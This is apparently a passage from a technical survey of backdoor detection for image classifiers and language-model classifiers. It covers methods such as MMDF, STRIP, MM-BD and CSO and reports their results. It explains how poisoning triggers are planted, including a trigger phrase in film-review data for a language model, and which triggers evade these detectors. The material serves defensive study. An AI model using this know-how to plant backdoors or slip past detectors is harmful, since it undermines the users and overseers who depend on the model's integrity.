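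The exception was the second attack, where the AUROC was only 60.9%. The attack succeeded 96.4% of the time, yet the trigger's strength was almost zero. A random half of the data contained about 1,240 poisoned images, which was already enough that a few more made no difference to the margin. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained the models on random 30% subsets instead, the AUROC rose to 99.3%. They could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender who didn't know this would have to try several subset sizes and train another large batch of models for each.

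The definition also fails for a backdoor planted with a single poisoned example z. Once z is left out of training, no remaining example carries the trigger, so k is always zero and there is no slope to measure.

One objection is that a natural feature may be stronger than the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that such a feature would itself be a more effective trigger, so a defence has no reason to flag the planted one first. This is reasonable if the goal is to find whatever makes a model easy to manipulate, and Tao and colleagues likewise consider natural and planted backdoors equally exploitable. But the reply doesn't fully answer the objection, for three reasons.

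- Strength is not the same as usefulness to an attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues measure a natural feature's strength on images that already contain it, while an attacker has to add it to images of other classes. A rare dog breed can be a strong feature, but nobody can easily attach it to a stop sign. The second attack shows the reverse, a very effective trigger with almost no measured strength.
- The stronger feature may lead to the wrong class. A yellow ball that produces "tennis ball" is no use to an attacker who wants a stop sign read as a speed limit.
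- Finding one weakness does not remove another. If the detector discards the tennis-ball photographs, the model loses a legitimate class and the planted trigger still works.

*Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which examines natural backdoors in models that process code, bases the distinction on the model's behaviour. It treats a legitimate feature as a risk when the model relies on it far more than the wider evidence supports. This criterion is close to strength, but it also requires judging how much reliance is justified, and the paper acknowledges that the boundary is not always clear.

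*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) instead assumes that a natural trigger imitates a real difference between two classes, as a patch showing a junco's eyes and beak does on a photograph of a hummingbird. The method starts with a trigger that another tool has found in a trained model, and a few clean images of each class. It then looks for the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between the source and target classes, also swap the model's predictions. If the trigger works mostly through these neurons, it is probably natural. Otherwise the method treats it as planted.

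This removed 78% to 100% of one scanner's false alarms on clean models, but up to 30% more of the planted backdoors went undetected. The method judges models, not individual training examples, but applying its assumption to both of Khaddaj and colleagues' examples should give sensible answers. In a clean reference set, a yellow ball distinguishes tennis balls from other classes but a hat does not distinguish cats, which is information the suspect dataset lacks.

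### Several triggers at once

A dataset can contain several triggers, but only one feature can be the strongest. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) planted ten triggers in CIFAR-10, each on a different 1% of the images. When all ten had the same target class, the average attack success rate was 98.5%. When each trigger was on 0.02% of the images (about ten), the most effective trigger succeeded 90.3% of the time and the least effective 1.8%. A model can therefore learn some triggers much more easily than others planted at the same rate.

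If several triggers are each on p images, at most one of them can satisfy Khaddaj and colleagues' assumption. Their search might still find more than one, because different random starts can end at different groups. They did not test datasets with independent triggers. They did test a three-part trigger, but all three patterns share a target class. Each poisoned training image has one of the patterns, and each test image has all three.

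A defender could also look for triggers one at a time. After removing the strongest group, they could delete its rows and columns from the table of influence weights and search again, without training any new models. It is hard to know when to stop, because even a dataset with no poisoned examples has a strongest feature. Once the search has removed all the triggers, it will start to flag natural features such as hats and rare dog breeds.

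## How can a deployed classifier spot a trigger in a single input?

Once a classifier is in use, the simplest test flags any input whose predicted class has an unusually large margin. This test is weak because many clean inputs also have large margins. A sharp photograph of a typical truck may have a margin of 16, while a photograph of a cat with a trigger added may reach only 14 for "dog", because part of the trigger's effect is used up offsetting the evidence for "cat". A threshold low enough to catch the cat would also flag the truck and every other clean image that is about as easy to classify.

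Setting a separate threshold for each class helps only partly, because easy images within a class still have larger margins than hard ones. Some classes also have very strong natural features. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that such features can produce unusually large detection statistics even in models without a backdoor. That paper covers tests of whole models, but the same features also enlarge the margins of single images.

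A better test measures how much of the margin depends on the abnormally strong activations that triggers often cause. Wang and colleagues' 2023 test, MMDF (Maximum-Margin Defense Framework), does this by comparing an input's margin in the original network with its margin in a copy whose activations are capped.

### Capping the activations

The output of a ReLU neuron has no upper limit. Capping lowers any output above a fixed limit to that limit. Suppose a neuron outputs at most 3 on clean images and 20 on images with the trigger, and each unit of output adds 0.5 to the "dog" logit. A cap of 4 changes nothing for clean images, but it cuts the neuron's contribution on triggered images from 10 to 2.

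The defender doesn't know which neurons respond to the trigger, or whether the model has a backdoor at all. Wang and colleagues therefore choose all the caps together, by minimising

(mean squared change in the logits of clean images) + λ × (average maximum margin of the classes)

The squared change keeps the caps from disturbing clean images. The maximum margins penalise caps that still allow some input, anywhere in the space of possible images, to reach a very large margin. The number λ sets the balance between the two. The procedure leaves the network's weights alone and works as follows:

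1. Collect a small set of clean images, which for CIFAR-10 means 50 per class, and set every cap to 1.
2. For each class, start from random images and adjust their pixels until the capped network gives that class as large a margin as possible.
3. Hold those images fixed and adjust the caps to lower the objective.
4. Raise λ if the capped network still classifies enough of the clean images correctly (95%, for example), and lower it otherwise.
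5. Repeat until the objective stops changing, for at most 300 rounds.

An earlier capping method from *MM-BD* penalised the size of the caps instead of the margins. It did much worse against the chessboard trigger, leaving an average attack success rate of 81.8%.

### The change in margin

Let c be the class that the original network predicts for a new input. The detection statistic is

S = margin of c in the original network − margin of c in the capped network

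Both margins are computed for class c, even if the capped network predicts another class. The capped margin is then negative, and S is larger than the original margin.

Clean images lose some margin too, because the caps are not perfect. The defender therefore computes S for the clean images and fits a bell curve to the results as the null distribution. MMDF flags a new input if, under this curve, the probability of a value at least as large as the input's S is below 0.005.

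Suppose S has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8 on clean images. The top 0.5% of a bell curve starts 2.576 standard deviations above the mean, so the threshold is 1.0 + 2.576 × 0.8, or about 3.06.

| Input | Original margin | Capped margin | S | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with a trigger, predicted "dog" | 14 | 5 | 9 | Yes |
| Ordinary clean image | 9 | 8.2 | 0.8 | No |
| Very easy clean truck | 16 | 14.6 | 1.4 | No |
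| Triggered image with a modest margin | 6 | −2 | 8 | Yes |

The truck has the largest original margin, but capping removes very little of it. The image in the last row has a smaller original margin than either clean image, so any threshold low enough to flag it would also flag both of them.

The defender can refuse to classify a flagged input, or can relabel it with the capped network's highest-scoring class other than c. For the cat in the table, "dog" still has the capped network's highest score, by a margin of 5, so the attack would succeed if c were not excluded. With "dog" excluded, the new label will probably be "cat", because the cat's natural features are still in the image. However, relabeling always gives a wrong label to a clean image that the network had classified correctly but MMDF flagged.

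Wang and colleagues' companion paper on overfitting describes a broader rule, which also flags every input that the two networks classify differently. This rule would flag a clean image near a class boundary whose margin falls from 0.5 to −0.3, even though its S of 0.8 is unremarkable. The published results probably come from the p-value alone, because MMDF's clean accuracy is mostly higher than the capped network's. That would be hard to achieve if MMDF used the capped network's class whenever the two networks differed.

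### Results against six attacks

The table gives averages over several CIFAR-10 models for each attack. The clean-label attack uses a patch as its trigger, and the blended trigger covers only a small area.

| Attack | Attack success, no defence | Capping only | MMDF | Triggered inputs given their true class by MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.41% | 2.21% | 0.09% | 86.01% |
| Clean-label patch | 94.13% | 1.74% | 0.01% | 86.81% |
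| Blended pattern | 95.08% | 4.00% | 1.24% | 86.92% |
| Chessboard | 99.26% | 26.19% | 0.45% | 67.35% |
| WaNet warp | 96.25% | 4.24% | 2.66% | 85.02% |
| Input-specific | 94.26% | 1.70% | 3.37% | 80.81% |

Measuring the change in margin helps with the chessboard trigger. Capping alone often fails to change the decision, but the margin still falls by an abnormal amount. Relabelling is less successful here, and about a third of the triggered images end up in a wrong class.

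For input-specific triggers, MMDF did slightly worse than capping alone. One likely reason is that MMDF keeps the original label whenever S looks normal, even if the capped network would have corrected it.

Wang and colleagues also plotted S for 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images under each attack. The two groups separated clearly for both patch triggers and overlapped for the other four. They then varied the threshold to draw ROC curves, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and concluded that S was effective against all six attacks.

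The accuracy figures also set upper limits on both error rates at the threshold of 0.005. A flagged input never keeps its original label. An input that the attack diverted to the target class and MMDF missed still counts as a successful attack in the table. For input-specific triggers, MMDF missed at most 3.37 of every 94.26 diverted inputs, so it caught at least 96.4% of them.

When MMDF flags a clean image that the classifier had labeled correctly, the correct prediction becomes an error. The false positive rate must therefore be at least as large as the fall in clean accuracy.

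| Attack | Clean accuracy before and after MMDF | True positive rate, at least | False positive rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 91.63% → 89.42% | 99.9% | 2.2% |
| Clean-label patch | 88.68% → 86.79% | 99.9% | 1.9% |
| Blended pattern | 91.57% → 90.04% | 98.7% | 1.5% |
| Chessboard | 91.26% → 89.12% | 99.5% | 2.1% |
| WaNet warp | 90.94% → 87.02% | 97.2% | 3.9% |
| Input-specific | 90.65% → 89.22% | 96.4% | 1.4% |
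| No attack | 91.41% → 88.99% | – | 2.4% |

The true positive rates count only the triggered inputs that the undefended classifier assigns to the target class. These rates are high, but the false positive rates are roughly three to eight times the intended 0.5%, or higher. Wang and colleagues warn that the actual rate may differ from 0.5% because a small clean set gives an inaccurate null distribution.

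Another likely cause is that they use the same clean images to choose the caps and to fit the null distribution. The caps are chosen to preserve the logits of those images, so S is probably smaller for them than for new clean images. A defender could avoid this by setting aside some clean images for the null distribution only.

On three other datasets, with only five clean images per class, MMDF reduced the patch attack's success rate to 0%. The chessboard attack on GTSRB still succeeded 17.95% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 31 points over five models. MMDF therefore probably failed badly on one or two models rather than slightly on all five.

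Choosing the caps took about 274 seconds for a CIFAR-10 model, compared with 25 seconds for the earlier capping method. The defender does this only once. Each new input then passes through both networks, which roughly doubles the computation. MMDF needs no training data, but the defender must be able to change the network's internal activations.

*BadActs* (2024), a defence for text models, also works on activations. It tries to remove the trigger's effect from them, whereas most earlier defences of this kind tried to remove the trigger's words. Removing words fails when the trigger is a more abstract feature of the text, and it can damage clean inputs.

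### Tests that perturb the input

A customer who uses a classifier through an online service can send it altered copies of an input and compare the predictions, even though they cannot cap its neurons' activations. If the trigger raises the target class's score enough, the classifier should keep predicting that class even when the rest of the image changes.

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends each input with up to 100 clean images, one at a time. When a clean handwritten 8 was blended with other digits, the predictions varied, but when the 8 carried a trigger, the classifier assigned every blend to the target class. STRIP averages the entropy of the predictions and flags inputs whose average is unusually low. The customer therefore needs the predicted probabilities and a small set of clean images.

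The threshold again comes from a bell curve fitted to clean inputs. For one small trigger on CIFAR-10, clean entropies had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so a false positive rate of 1% put the threshold at 0.28. All 2,000 triggered images had entropies below 0.00000001, so STRIP caught them all.

The white square on MNIST was harder to detect because clean entropies averaged only 0.196. At the same false positive rate, STRIP missed 1.85% of the triggered digits. For a false positive rate of 0.05%, the fitted bell curve gave a negative threshold, which would never have flagged anything because entropy cannot be negative. The detector's threshold lies in the tail of the curve, where the fit can be too poor to use even if the curve describes most clean inputs well.

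Blending can also destroy the trigger. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that STRIP had an AUROC of 98.9% against patches on CIFAR-10 but 47.5% against warps, which is no better than guessing. Partial backdoors, which work only on certain source classes, cause a similar problem because they also depend on source-class features, which blending weakens. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP is not designed for such triggers.

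Guo and colleagues' own test uses only predicted labels. It makes five copies of the input by multiplying all pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, caps the values at the maximum brightness, and counts how many copies keep the original label. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 97.1% against patch triggers and 91.8% against warping triggers. The lowest AUROC was 81.6%, against a clean-label attack with an adversarial pattern covering the whole image. Running the copies together as a batch made inference only about 5% slower.

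This test also gives false alarms on easy clean inputs, because images of some classes tend to keep their label when the pixels get brighter. Guo and colleagues used 100 clean images per class to adjust the score for each class, but this raised the average AUROC only from 92.8% to 93.3%. The unadjusted score is also coarse, since five copies allow only six possible values. Even the strictest setting, which flags an input only when all five labels stay unchanged, may flag too many clean images for a defender who wants a false positive rate of 0.5%.

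### Removing one region at a time

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, published a method called TRIM, which tries to locate the trigger and remove it. TRIM needs only the classifier's predicted labels and no clean images, though it does use other pretrained models. It works in four steps:

1. A segmentation model divides the image into regions, and TRIM sets aside those that cover more than a quarter of the image, since they probably show the main object or the background.
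2. For each remaining region, TRIM fills in the area with plausible content and asks the classifier for a new prediction.
3. It flags the region if the prediction changes.
4. It fills in all the flagged regions together and uses the classifier's prediction for the repaired image.

On CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced the average success rate of five attacks from 97.9% to 3.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.8%. It did worse against input-specific triggers, which still succeeded 16.34% of the time. In tests with four less conventional kinds of trigger, its false positive rate was between 2.9% and 6.2%.

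A raw margin test mistakenly flags easy clean images, while TRIM should more often flag clean images with small margins, because removing an ear or a wheel can be enough to change a close decision. TRIM can also miss two triggers in one image if either is strong enough to keep the label unchanged on its own. A warp bends the whole image, so removing one region would leave most of the trigger in place, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not test warps.

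TRIM's running time depends mainly on how it fills in the regions. With an image-generating model, this took about 7 seconds per photograph on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A simple algorithm that copies in colours from neighbouring pixels takes about 0.02 seconds per region. TRIM also keeps a record of regions it has already checked, so after 1,000 CIFAR-10 images it had to fill in only about 10% of the candidate regions.

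The table compares what each method needs. It includes *TED++* (2025), a detector that examines how an input's internal features change from layer to layer.

| Method | Access to the classifier | Clean images |
|---|---|---|
| MMDF | Internal activations | 50 per class on CIFAR-10, 5 per class on other datasets |
| TED++ | Internal activations | At least 2 per class |
| STRIP | Predicted probabilities | A small set for blending and for the threshold |
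| SCALE-UP | Predicted labels | None, or 100 per class for the adjusted version |
| TRIM | Predicted labels | None |

### Choosing a threshold

A defender can avoid the bell curve by ranking the scores of clean images directly. Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, give a rule of this kind that works with almost any score. To keep the false positive rate below α with probability at least 1 − δ, the defender places the threshold so that this share of the n clean scores lies below it:

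1 − α + √(log(2/δ) / (2n))

The square root is a safety margin that accounts for the limited number of clean images. The guarantee holds only if α is larger than the square root, because otherwise the share would exceed 1. With 500 clean images and δ = 5%, the lowest false positive rate the rule can guarantee is about 6.1%. Guaranteeing 0.5% would take about 74,000 clean images.

This rule is more cautious than necessary when the defender needs just one threshold. If the threshold is the highest score among n clean images, the false positive rate exceeds α with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, so about 600 images are enough to keep it below 0.5% with 95% confidence. MMDF uses the same images to set the caps and the threshold, but this guarantee requires images that were not used to set the caps. They must also resemble the images that the classifier will see in use. A single odd image among them can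 raise the threshold enough that the detector misses many triggers.

Xian and colleagues combined their rule with a score that measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of clean images. The combination had an AUROC of at least 92% against each of ten attacks on CIFAR-10, including 93% against warps. Its AUROC fell to 71% against one adaptive attack on GTSRB.

### How many alarms are real?

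Suppose one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, and the detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. Among a million inputs:

| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 100 | 95 |
| Clean | 999,900 | about 5,000 |

Only 95 of about 5,095 alarms, or about 2%, are real. At a false positive rate of 2.4%, the lower limit for MMDF on models without a backdoor, the share of real alarms falls to about 0.4%, or roughly one in 250.

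What happens to a flagged input therefore matters. A person could perhaps check 5,000 flagged images out of a million, but a car that has to read a street sign immediately cannot wait for that check. Automatic relabelling would protect the classifier from 95 triggered inputs but would mislabel nearly all of the 5,000 clean ones, since most of them already had the right label. Relabelling may still be worthwhile if a successful attack does far more damage than an ordinary mistake.

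For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%. In the earlier example, where S had a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, this would raise the threshold from 3.06 to about 3.98. The triggered cat, with an S of 9, would still be far above it. A much stricter threshold may miss few additional patches, because their statistics separate clearly from those of clean images, but it would miss more of the triggers whose statistics overlap with those of clean images. The defender would also have to assume that the bell curve holds far into its tail, because 500 clean images are too few to measure a rate of one in 10,000.

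A defender can learn more from counting alarms over time than from any single alarm. If the 5,000 false alarms were spread evenly over ten predicted classes, each class would have about 500 alarms, except the target class, which would have about 595. Chance would normally change these counts by only about 20 to 25. In practice, some classes produce more false alarms than others, so the defender would have to compare each class with its own usual rate.

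## Is the margin signal stronger for a whole class than for one sample?

The margin signal is usually stronger for a whole class, because a defender who tests a class can choose the input. To find out whether "dog" is a target class, the defender can search all possible inputs for the one with the largest "dog" margin. Unlike a poisoned cat image, that input can leave out cat features and combine the trigger with natural dog features.

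Suppose the effects of the trigger and the natural features add up. In the earlier example, a trigger with a push of 15 gave a poisoned cat image a margin of only 10. If natural dog features can contribute up to 18, the best possible input has a "dog" margin of about 33. The other classes have only natural features and reach about 18, so "dog" stands out clearly.

### The MM-BD test

Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a test for whole models, called MM-BD like their paper. The defender needs only the finished model, with no training data, no clean images and no clean model for comparison. The test has four steps:

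1. For each class c, start from random pixels and adjust them by gradient ascent to raise the margin of c, keeping every pixel within its legal range.
2. Do this from 30 random starts and keep the largest margin found.
3. Set aside the largest of the K class values, r, and fit a Gamma distribution (a skewed curve over positive numbers) to the others. This is the null distribution, and H(r) is the share of it that lies below r.
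4. Compute p = 1 − H(r)^(K−1). If p is below 0.05, report a backdoor and name the class with the value r as the target.

H(r)^(K−1) is the probability that K − 1 independent draws from the null distribution all fall below r, so p is the probability that at least one of them reaches r. The exponent accounts for the defender having picked the largest value, since with many classes one value will be fairly large by chance.

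Suppose a model has ten classes, and that the Gamma curve fitted to nine of them has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. The result then depends on the tenth class as follows:

| Largest margin r | H(r) | p-value | Backdoor reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.5 | 0.99 | 0.086 | No |
| 31.6 | 0.9943 | 0.05 | Borderline |
| 34.7 | 0.999 | 0.009 | Yes |

A class can therefore lie in the top 1% of the null distribution without triggering a report.

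The search has to maximise the margin itself. Wang and colleagues also tried maximising only the class's logit and computing the margin afterwards. In a clean model trained on Tiny-ImageNet, an input optimised for "plunger" also had a high logit for "drumstick", which looks similar, so its margin was small. Many such small margins in the null distribution can make an ordinary class with no lookalike seem like a target.

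### How often the test finds the target class

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and five triggers. They tested each trigger with one source class and with all nine non-target classes, which made ten attacks, and trained 30 models for each attack. They counted a detection only if the test also identified the correct target class.

| Trigger | One source class | Nine source classes |
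|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| Single pixel | 83.3% | 100% |
| BadNets patch | 90.0% | 100% |
| Single-colour patch | 76.7% | 100% |
| Blended patch | 86.7% | 100% |

The average is 84.7% with one source class and 98.0% with nine. This fits the linear derivation, which guarantees the trigger alone a margin of 2τ only if the attacker poisons images from every rival class.

The test also flagged more clean models than its threshold implies. The next table gives the rates across all CIFAR-10 models at four thresholds.

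| Threshold for p | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.3% | 91.3% |
| 0.02 | 11.3% | 88.0% |
| 0.01 | 6.7% | 85.3% |
| 0.005 | 0% | 82.3% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the false alarms on CIFAR-10 to the small number of classes, since nine values are too few to fit a reliable null distribution. Excluding the largest value from the fit probably contributes too. In a clean model, the other nine values are the smallest of ten, so the fitted curve is too low and too narrow, and the largest value looks more extreme than it is. Both problems should shrink as the number of classes grows, and the test flagged none of the 30 clean models trained on CIFAR-100. A threshold of 0.005 avoids the false alarms on CIFAR-10 but lowers the detection rate by nine percentage points.

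The MM-BD test doesn't assume any particular kind of trigger, whereas an older detector, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small patch that diverts images to a class. Neural Cleanse found 96.7% of the nine-source BadNets backdoors but only 36.7% of the single-pixel ones. It was also slower, taking 308 seconds for a CIFAR-10 model compared with 27 seconds for MM-BD.

However, results depend on the network design. *ArcGen* (2025), which presents a rival detector, tested MM-BD on ImageNet models with BadNets triggers. MM-BD's AUROC ranged from 47% to 94% across eight network designs and was close to 50% for three of them.

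Estimating the null distribution also requires most classes to be clean. If the attacker makes every class a target, each with its own trigger and source class, no clean class remains from which to estimate a normal margin. Wang and colleagues found that the maximum margins in such models were still clearly larger than those in clean models, so a defender who had clean models for comparison could use them to set a threshold.

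### From a suspect class to suspect samples

Identifying the target class makes poisoned samples much easier to find. In an earlier example, a detector flagged 450 poisoned images and 2,475 clean ones in a dataset of 50,000. If the dataset has ten equal classes and all the poisoned images are labelled "dog", running the detector only on that class flags the same 450 poisoned images but only about 250 clean ones. The share of flags that are correct rises from about 15% to 64%.

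The same applies to a model in use. In the previous section's example, a detector raised 95 real alarms and about 5,000 false ones per million inputs. If the false alarms are spread evenly over ten classes, about 500 of them concern the class that MM-BD named. When the defender ignores alarms for the other classes, the share of alarms that are real rises from 2% to 16%. But if MM-BD has named the wrong class, the defender will ignore every real alarm.

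MM-BD does not help choose among the samples within the class. Its search returns the most extreme input the model allows, which may not look like any poisoned image. In *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026) note that optimising pixels directly often produces fine-grained patterns that are hard to interpret. They get smoother images by optimising frequencies instead, but warn that even these are not recovered training images.

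The maximum margin doesn't work as a threshold either, because no real image can exceed the true maximum for its class, and both poisoned and clean images may fall far below it.

A defender therefore needs a second test that works on samples. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, combined the two steps by estimating the trigger itself. They first train a classifier on the suspect dataset. For each pair of a source class s and a target class t, they then look for a faint pattern v with two properties:

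- Adding v to images labelled s makes the classifier assign at least 95% of them to t.
- Subtracting v from images labelled t changes as many of their predictions as possible.

The search starts at v = 0, takes small steps and stops once it reaches 95%, which keeps v small. If s and t are the classes in a real attack, the attacker's faint trigger shows that a small v exists. Other class pairs should need a much larger v. Xiang and colleagues compare the sizes using a p-value similar to MM-BD's and identify the target class from the pair with an unusually small v.

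The defender then uses the same pattern v to find the poisoned samples, removing every image x labelled t that the classifier no longer assigns to t once v is subtracted. A poisoned image is a source image plus the trigger, so subtracting the trigger approximately restores the original, and the classifier assigns it to the source class again. A clean image of the target class should still be classified as t after the subtraction.

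Xiang and colleagues tested this method on CIFAR-10 with 18 attacks and two network designs, and the method identified the correct target class every time. It removed 83% to 100% of the poisoned images, along with 0% to 20.9% of the clean images in the target class. In one typical case, it removed 474 of 500 poisoned images and about 420 clean ones. After retraining, no attack succeeded more than 4.9% of the time.

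Even at the highest false positive rate, the method wrongly removes only about 2% of the dataset, because it removes images from only one of the ten classes. However, it is designed for faint additive triggers. A patch replaces the pixels underneath it, so subtracting a pattern cannot restore them. Also, if the first step names the wrong class, every image the second step removes is clean.

*Poison as a Cure* (2019) describes a defence that works in the same order. It first finds the target and source classes, then filters the poisoned samples out of the target class. It also relabels the removed samples with their correct source class and retrains the model on them, which helps it unlearn the trigger.

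### Suppressing a class's natural features

MM-BD can fail when natural features obscure the trigger's contribution. Suppose natural features give most classes a maximum margin of about 20 but give "truck" 32, and a weak trigger adds 10 to "dog". "Dog" then reaches only about 30, still below "truck", so the test either misses the backdoor or flags the wrong class. If the defender could remove 90% of the natural contribution without reducing the trigger's, "truck" would fall to 3.2 and most other classes to about 2, while "dog" would have about 12.

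*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (CSO), published in December 2025, first considers linear classifiers in which each class's weights are a weighted sum of that class's training samples. If the defender allows only inputs perpendicular to all of a class's clean samples, the logit for that class is always zero when the class is unpoisoned. The target class's weights also include poisoned samples, and the part of those samples outside the span of the clean ones still gives a positive logit.

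This argument requires the clean samples to leave some directions unused. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, and each image has only 3,072 pixel values, so the clean images would normally cover every direction and the constraint would leave nothing to search. The practical method avoids this by using the network's internal features and only a few images, and by replacing the strict constraint with a penalty.

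The defender needs a few clean images of each class, ten in the main experiments. Let F(x) be the features of image x in the last convolutional layer. For each class t, the defender learns a mask m_t, with values between 0 and 1, that picks out the class's natural features. The classifier should recognise the class from the masked features and fail to recognise it from the rest. The penalty for a candidate input z is then

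C_t(z) = average over clean images x of class t of max(0, cos(F(z), m_t ⊙ F(x)))

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors. It is close to 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The search maximises

margin of class t at z − λ × C_t(z)

with λ = 400. Lowering the average cosine by 0.01 is therefore worth as much as 4 units of margin. After the search, the defender applies MM-BD's p-value to the margins alone, without the penalty.

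The tests deliberately used about the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked well. Each percentage in the table comes from ten models, tested five times with different random starts. Some attacks used only one source class and added cover images.

| CIFAR-10 attack | Poisoning rate | MM-BD | MM-BD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, nine source classes | 0.1% | 82% | 92% |
| Patch, one source class | 0.1% | 66% | 96% |
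| Patch, one source class, cover images | 0.1% | 40% | 70% |
| Single pixel, one source class, cover images | 3% | 20% | 94% |
| Warp, nine source classes | 5% | 90% | 88% |
| Warp, one source class | 5% | 0% | 20% |
| Reduced colours, nine source classes | 1% | 0% | 36% |
| Clean models wrongly flagged | – | 14% | 4% |

CSO improved detection in most cases while reducing false alarms, so the gain didn't come just from a looser threshold. Detection improved most for attacks with one source class, where MM-BD was weakest, but CSO still missed most one-source warp attacks.

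Ten clean images per class were enough. Five gave almost the same results, but using only one raised the false positive rate to 30%. Mislabelling 30% of the clean images reduced detection of the one-source patch attack only from 96% to 90%.

The method depends on triggered images having different internal features from natural images of the target class. In the last convolutional layer, the average cosine similarity to the target class's natural features was 0.32 for images with a BadNets patch and 0.56 for clean images of the target class. For the reduced-colours trigger, the two figures were closer, at 0.63 and 0.73, which may explain why CSO found only 36% of those backdoors.

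The paper also tried to defeat CSO with a trigger made of natural features, by blending pieces of a dog's face into images of other classes and making "dog" the target class. CSO still detected at least 90% of these backdoors, possibly because the trigger always came from the same picture of a dog, so the model could learn details that other dogs do not share.

The penalty might also work as a test for single samples. Yang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, computing a CSO-based statistic for each sample in a suspicious group and combining the results. They developed the idea for an attack with no trigger, in which the attacker adds images from an unknown class and labels them all as one known class. Their detector is meant to find inputs that the model classifies confidently even though their features resemble none of the known classes.

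A cat with a patch, labelled "dog", might fit that description if the defender compared its features only with those of dogs. A photograph of a rare dog breed might fit it too, because ten clean images are unlikely to include that breed.

### Searching for trigger words in language models

In text, many words act like triggers even without an attack. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied language models used as classifiers in *CSO-LLM*. These models answer with a single token (a word or part of one), such as "positive". They trained a small model on film reviews, adding "Tell me seriously" to 0.5% of the negative reviews and labelling those positive. They then searched for the three-word phrase that most shifted the model's answers on negative reviews towards "positive".

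The margin here is the probability of the target answer minus the probability of the correct one, averaged over clean texts with the phrase added. The highest margin was 0.999 in the poisoned model and 0.997 in a clean one, so it could not reveal the backdoor. The real trigger ranked 1,892nd, behind phrases built from words like "effortlessly" and "beautifully".

A defender could ban such words from the search, but would need a complete list for every task. The CSO penalty has a similar effect without a list. For a candidate phrase z, the search minimises

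J(z) = −(average margin) + λ × C(z)

C(z) is the average cosine between two directions in one of the network's internal layers. The first is the change that z causes in the features of a text from outside the target class, and the second runs from that text's features to those of a text in the target class. A word like "masterpiece" has a high C because it makes a negative review's features more like those of a positive review, while an innocuous trigger changes the answer without relying on this shift in features.

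The table shows three single words in the poisoned model, with λ = 50.

| Word | Average margin | C | J | Rank by margin | Rank by J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | −0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 1 | 2,354 |
| infectious | −0.437 | 0.238 | 12.3 | 7 | 554 |
| seriously | −0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 830 | 2 |

The full search scores each token on its own, keeps the best 20, and extends them one token at a time until J barely improves. With at least five classes, the defender then uses MM-BD's p-value. With fewer classes, there are too few values for a null distribution, so Li and colleagues report a backdoor if the largest margin exceeds 0.9.

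The main experiments used 50 clean texts and λ = 30. To choose λ and the layer, Li and colleagues planted a known trigger in copies of the model and checked which settings detected it. They tested four language models on film reviews and on questions sorted into seven topics. They used ten poisoned models for each attack and ten clean models for each combination of language model and task. The search with CSO detected between 6 and 10 of the ten poisoned models, usually 9 or 10, and flagged at most 2 clean ones. The same search without the penalty detected at most 3 poisoned models and flagged at least 8 clean ones.

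CSO detected none of ten models in which the trigger was "fabulous magnificent" and the target answer was "positive". This trigger is less selective, however. In those models, half of the 20 other positive words Li and colleagues tried diverted at least 42% of negative reviews to "positive". An existing filter that removes out-of-place words also caught both trigger words.

Unlike MM-BD's optimised images, the phrases found by this search can be used to find poisoned samples directly. In 20 models of the largest size, trained on the topic task and poisoned with "Tell me seriously", the search recovered 55 of the 60 trigger words, compared with 13 without the penalty. The search takes about 23 hours for one of the smaller models. A faster version takes 20 minutes but works on the numerical representations of words, so it detects backdoors without recovering the trigger.

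A defender who recovers the complete phrase "Tell me seriously" can search the training data or new inputs for exact matches, and few clean reviews are likely to contain it. Recovering only "seriously" would be much less useful because the word also appears in many clean reviews.

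## When do margin tests miss triggers or flag clean samples?

Most of the published evidence on how margin tests fail comes from MM-BD, which tests whole models. Some of its failures also affect single-sample tests, but others occur only because MM-BD compares each class with the rest.

### Weakly learned triggers

A margin test can find a trigger only if the model has learned it. Wang and colleagues trained ten CIFAR-10 models with a clean-label attack at each of four poisoning rates. The rates must be shares of the target class, because the attack poisons only images from that class, which makes up 10% of the dataset.

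| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Attack success | Backdoors MM-BD found | Attack success after capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 20 | 11.3% | 1 of 10 | 1.7% |
| 1.5% | 75 | 65.1% | 6 of 10 | 1.7% |
| 6% | 300 | 88.3% | 8 of 10 | 1.6% |
| 25% | 1,250 | 94.1% | 10 of 10 | 1.8% |

Detection improves as the attack gets stronger, though ten models per rate give only a rough estimate. Detecting 6 of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 26% to 88%.

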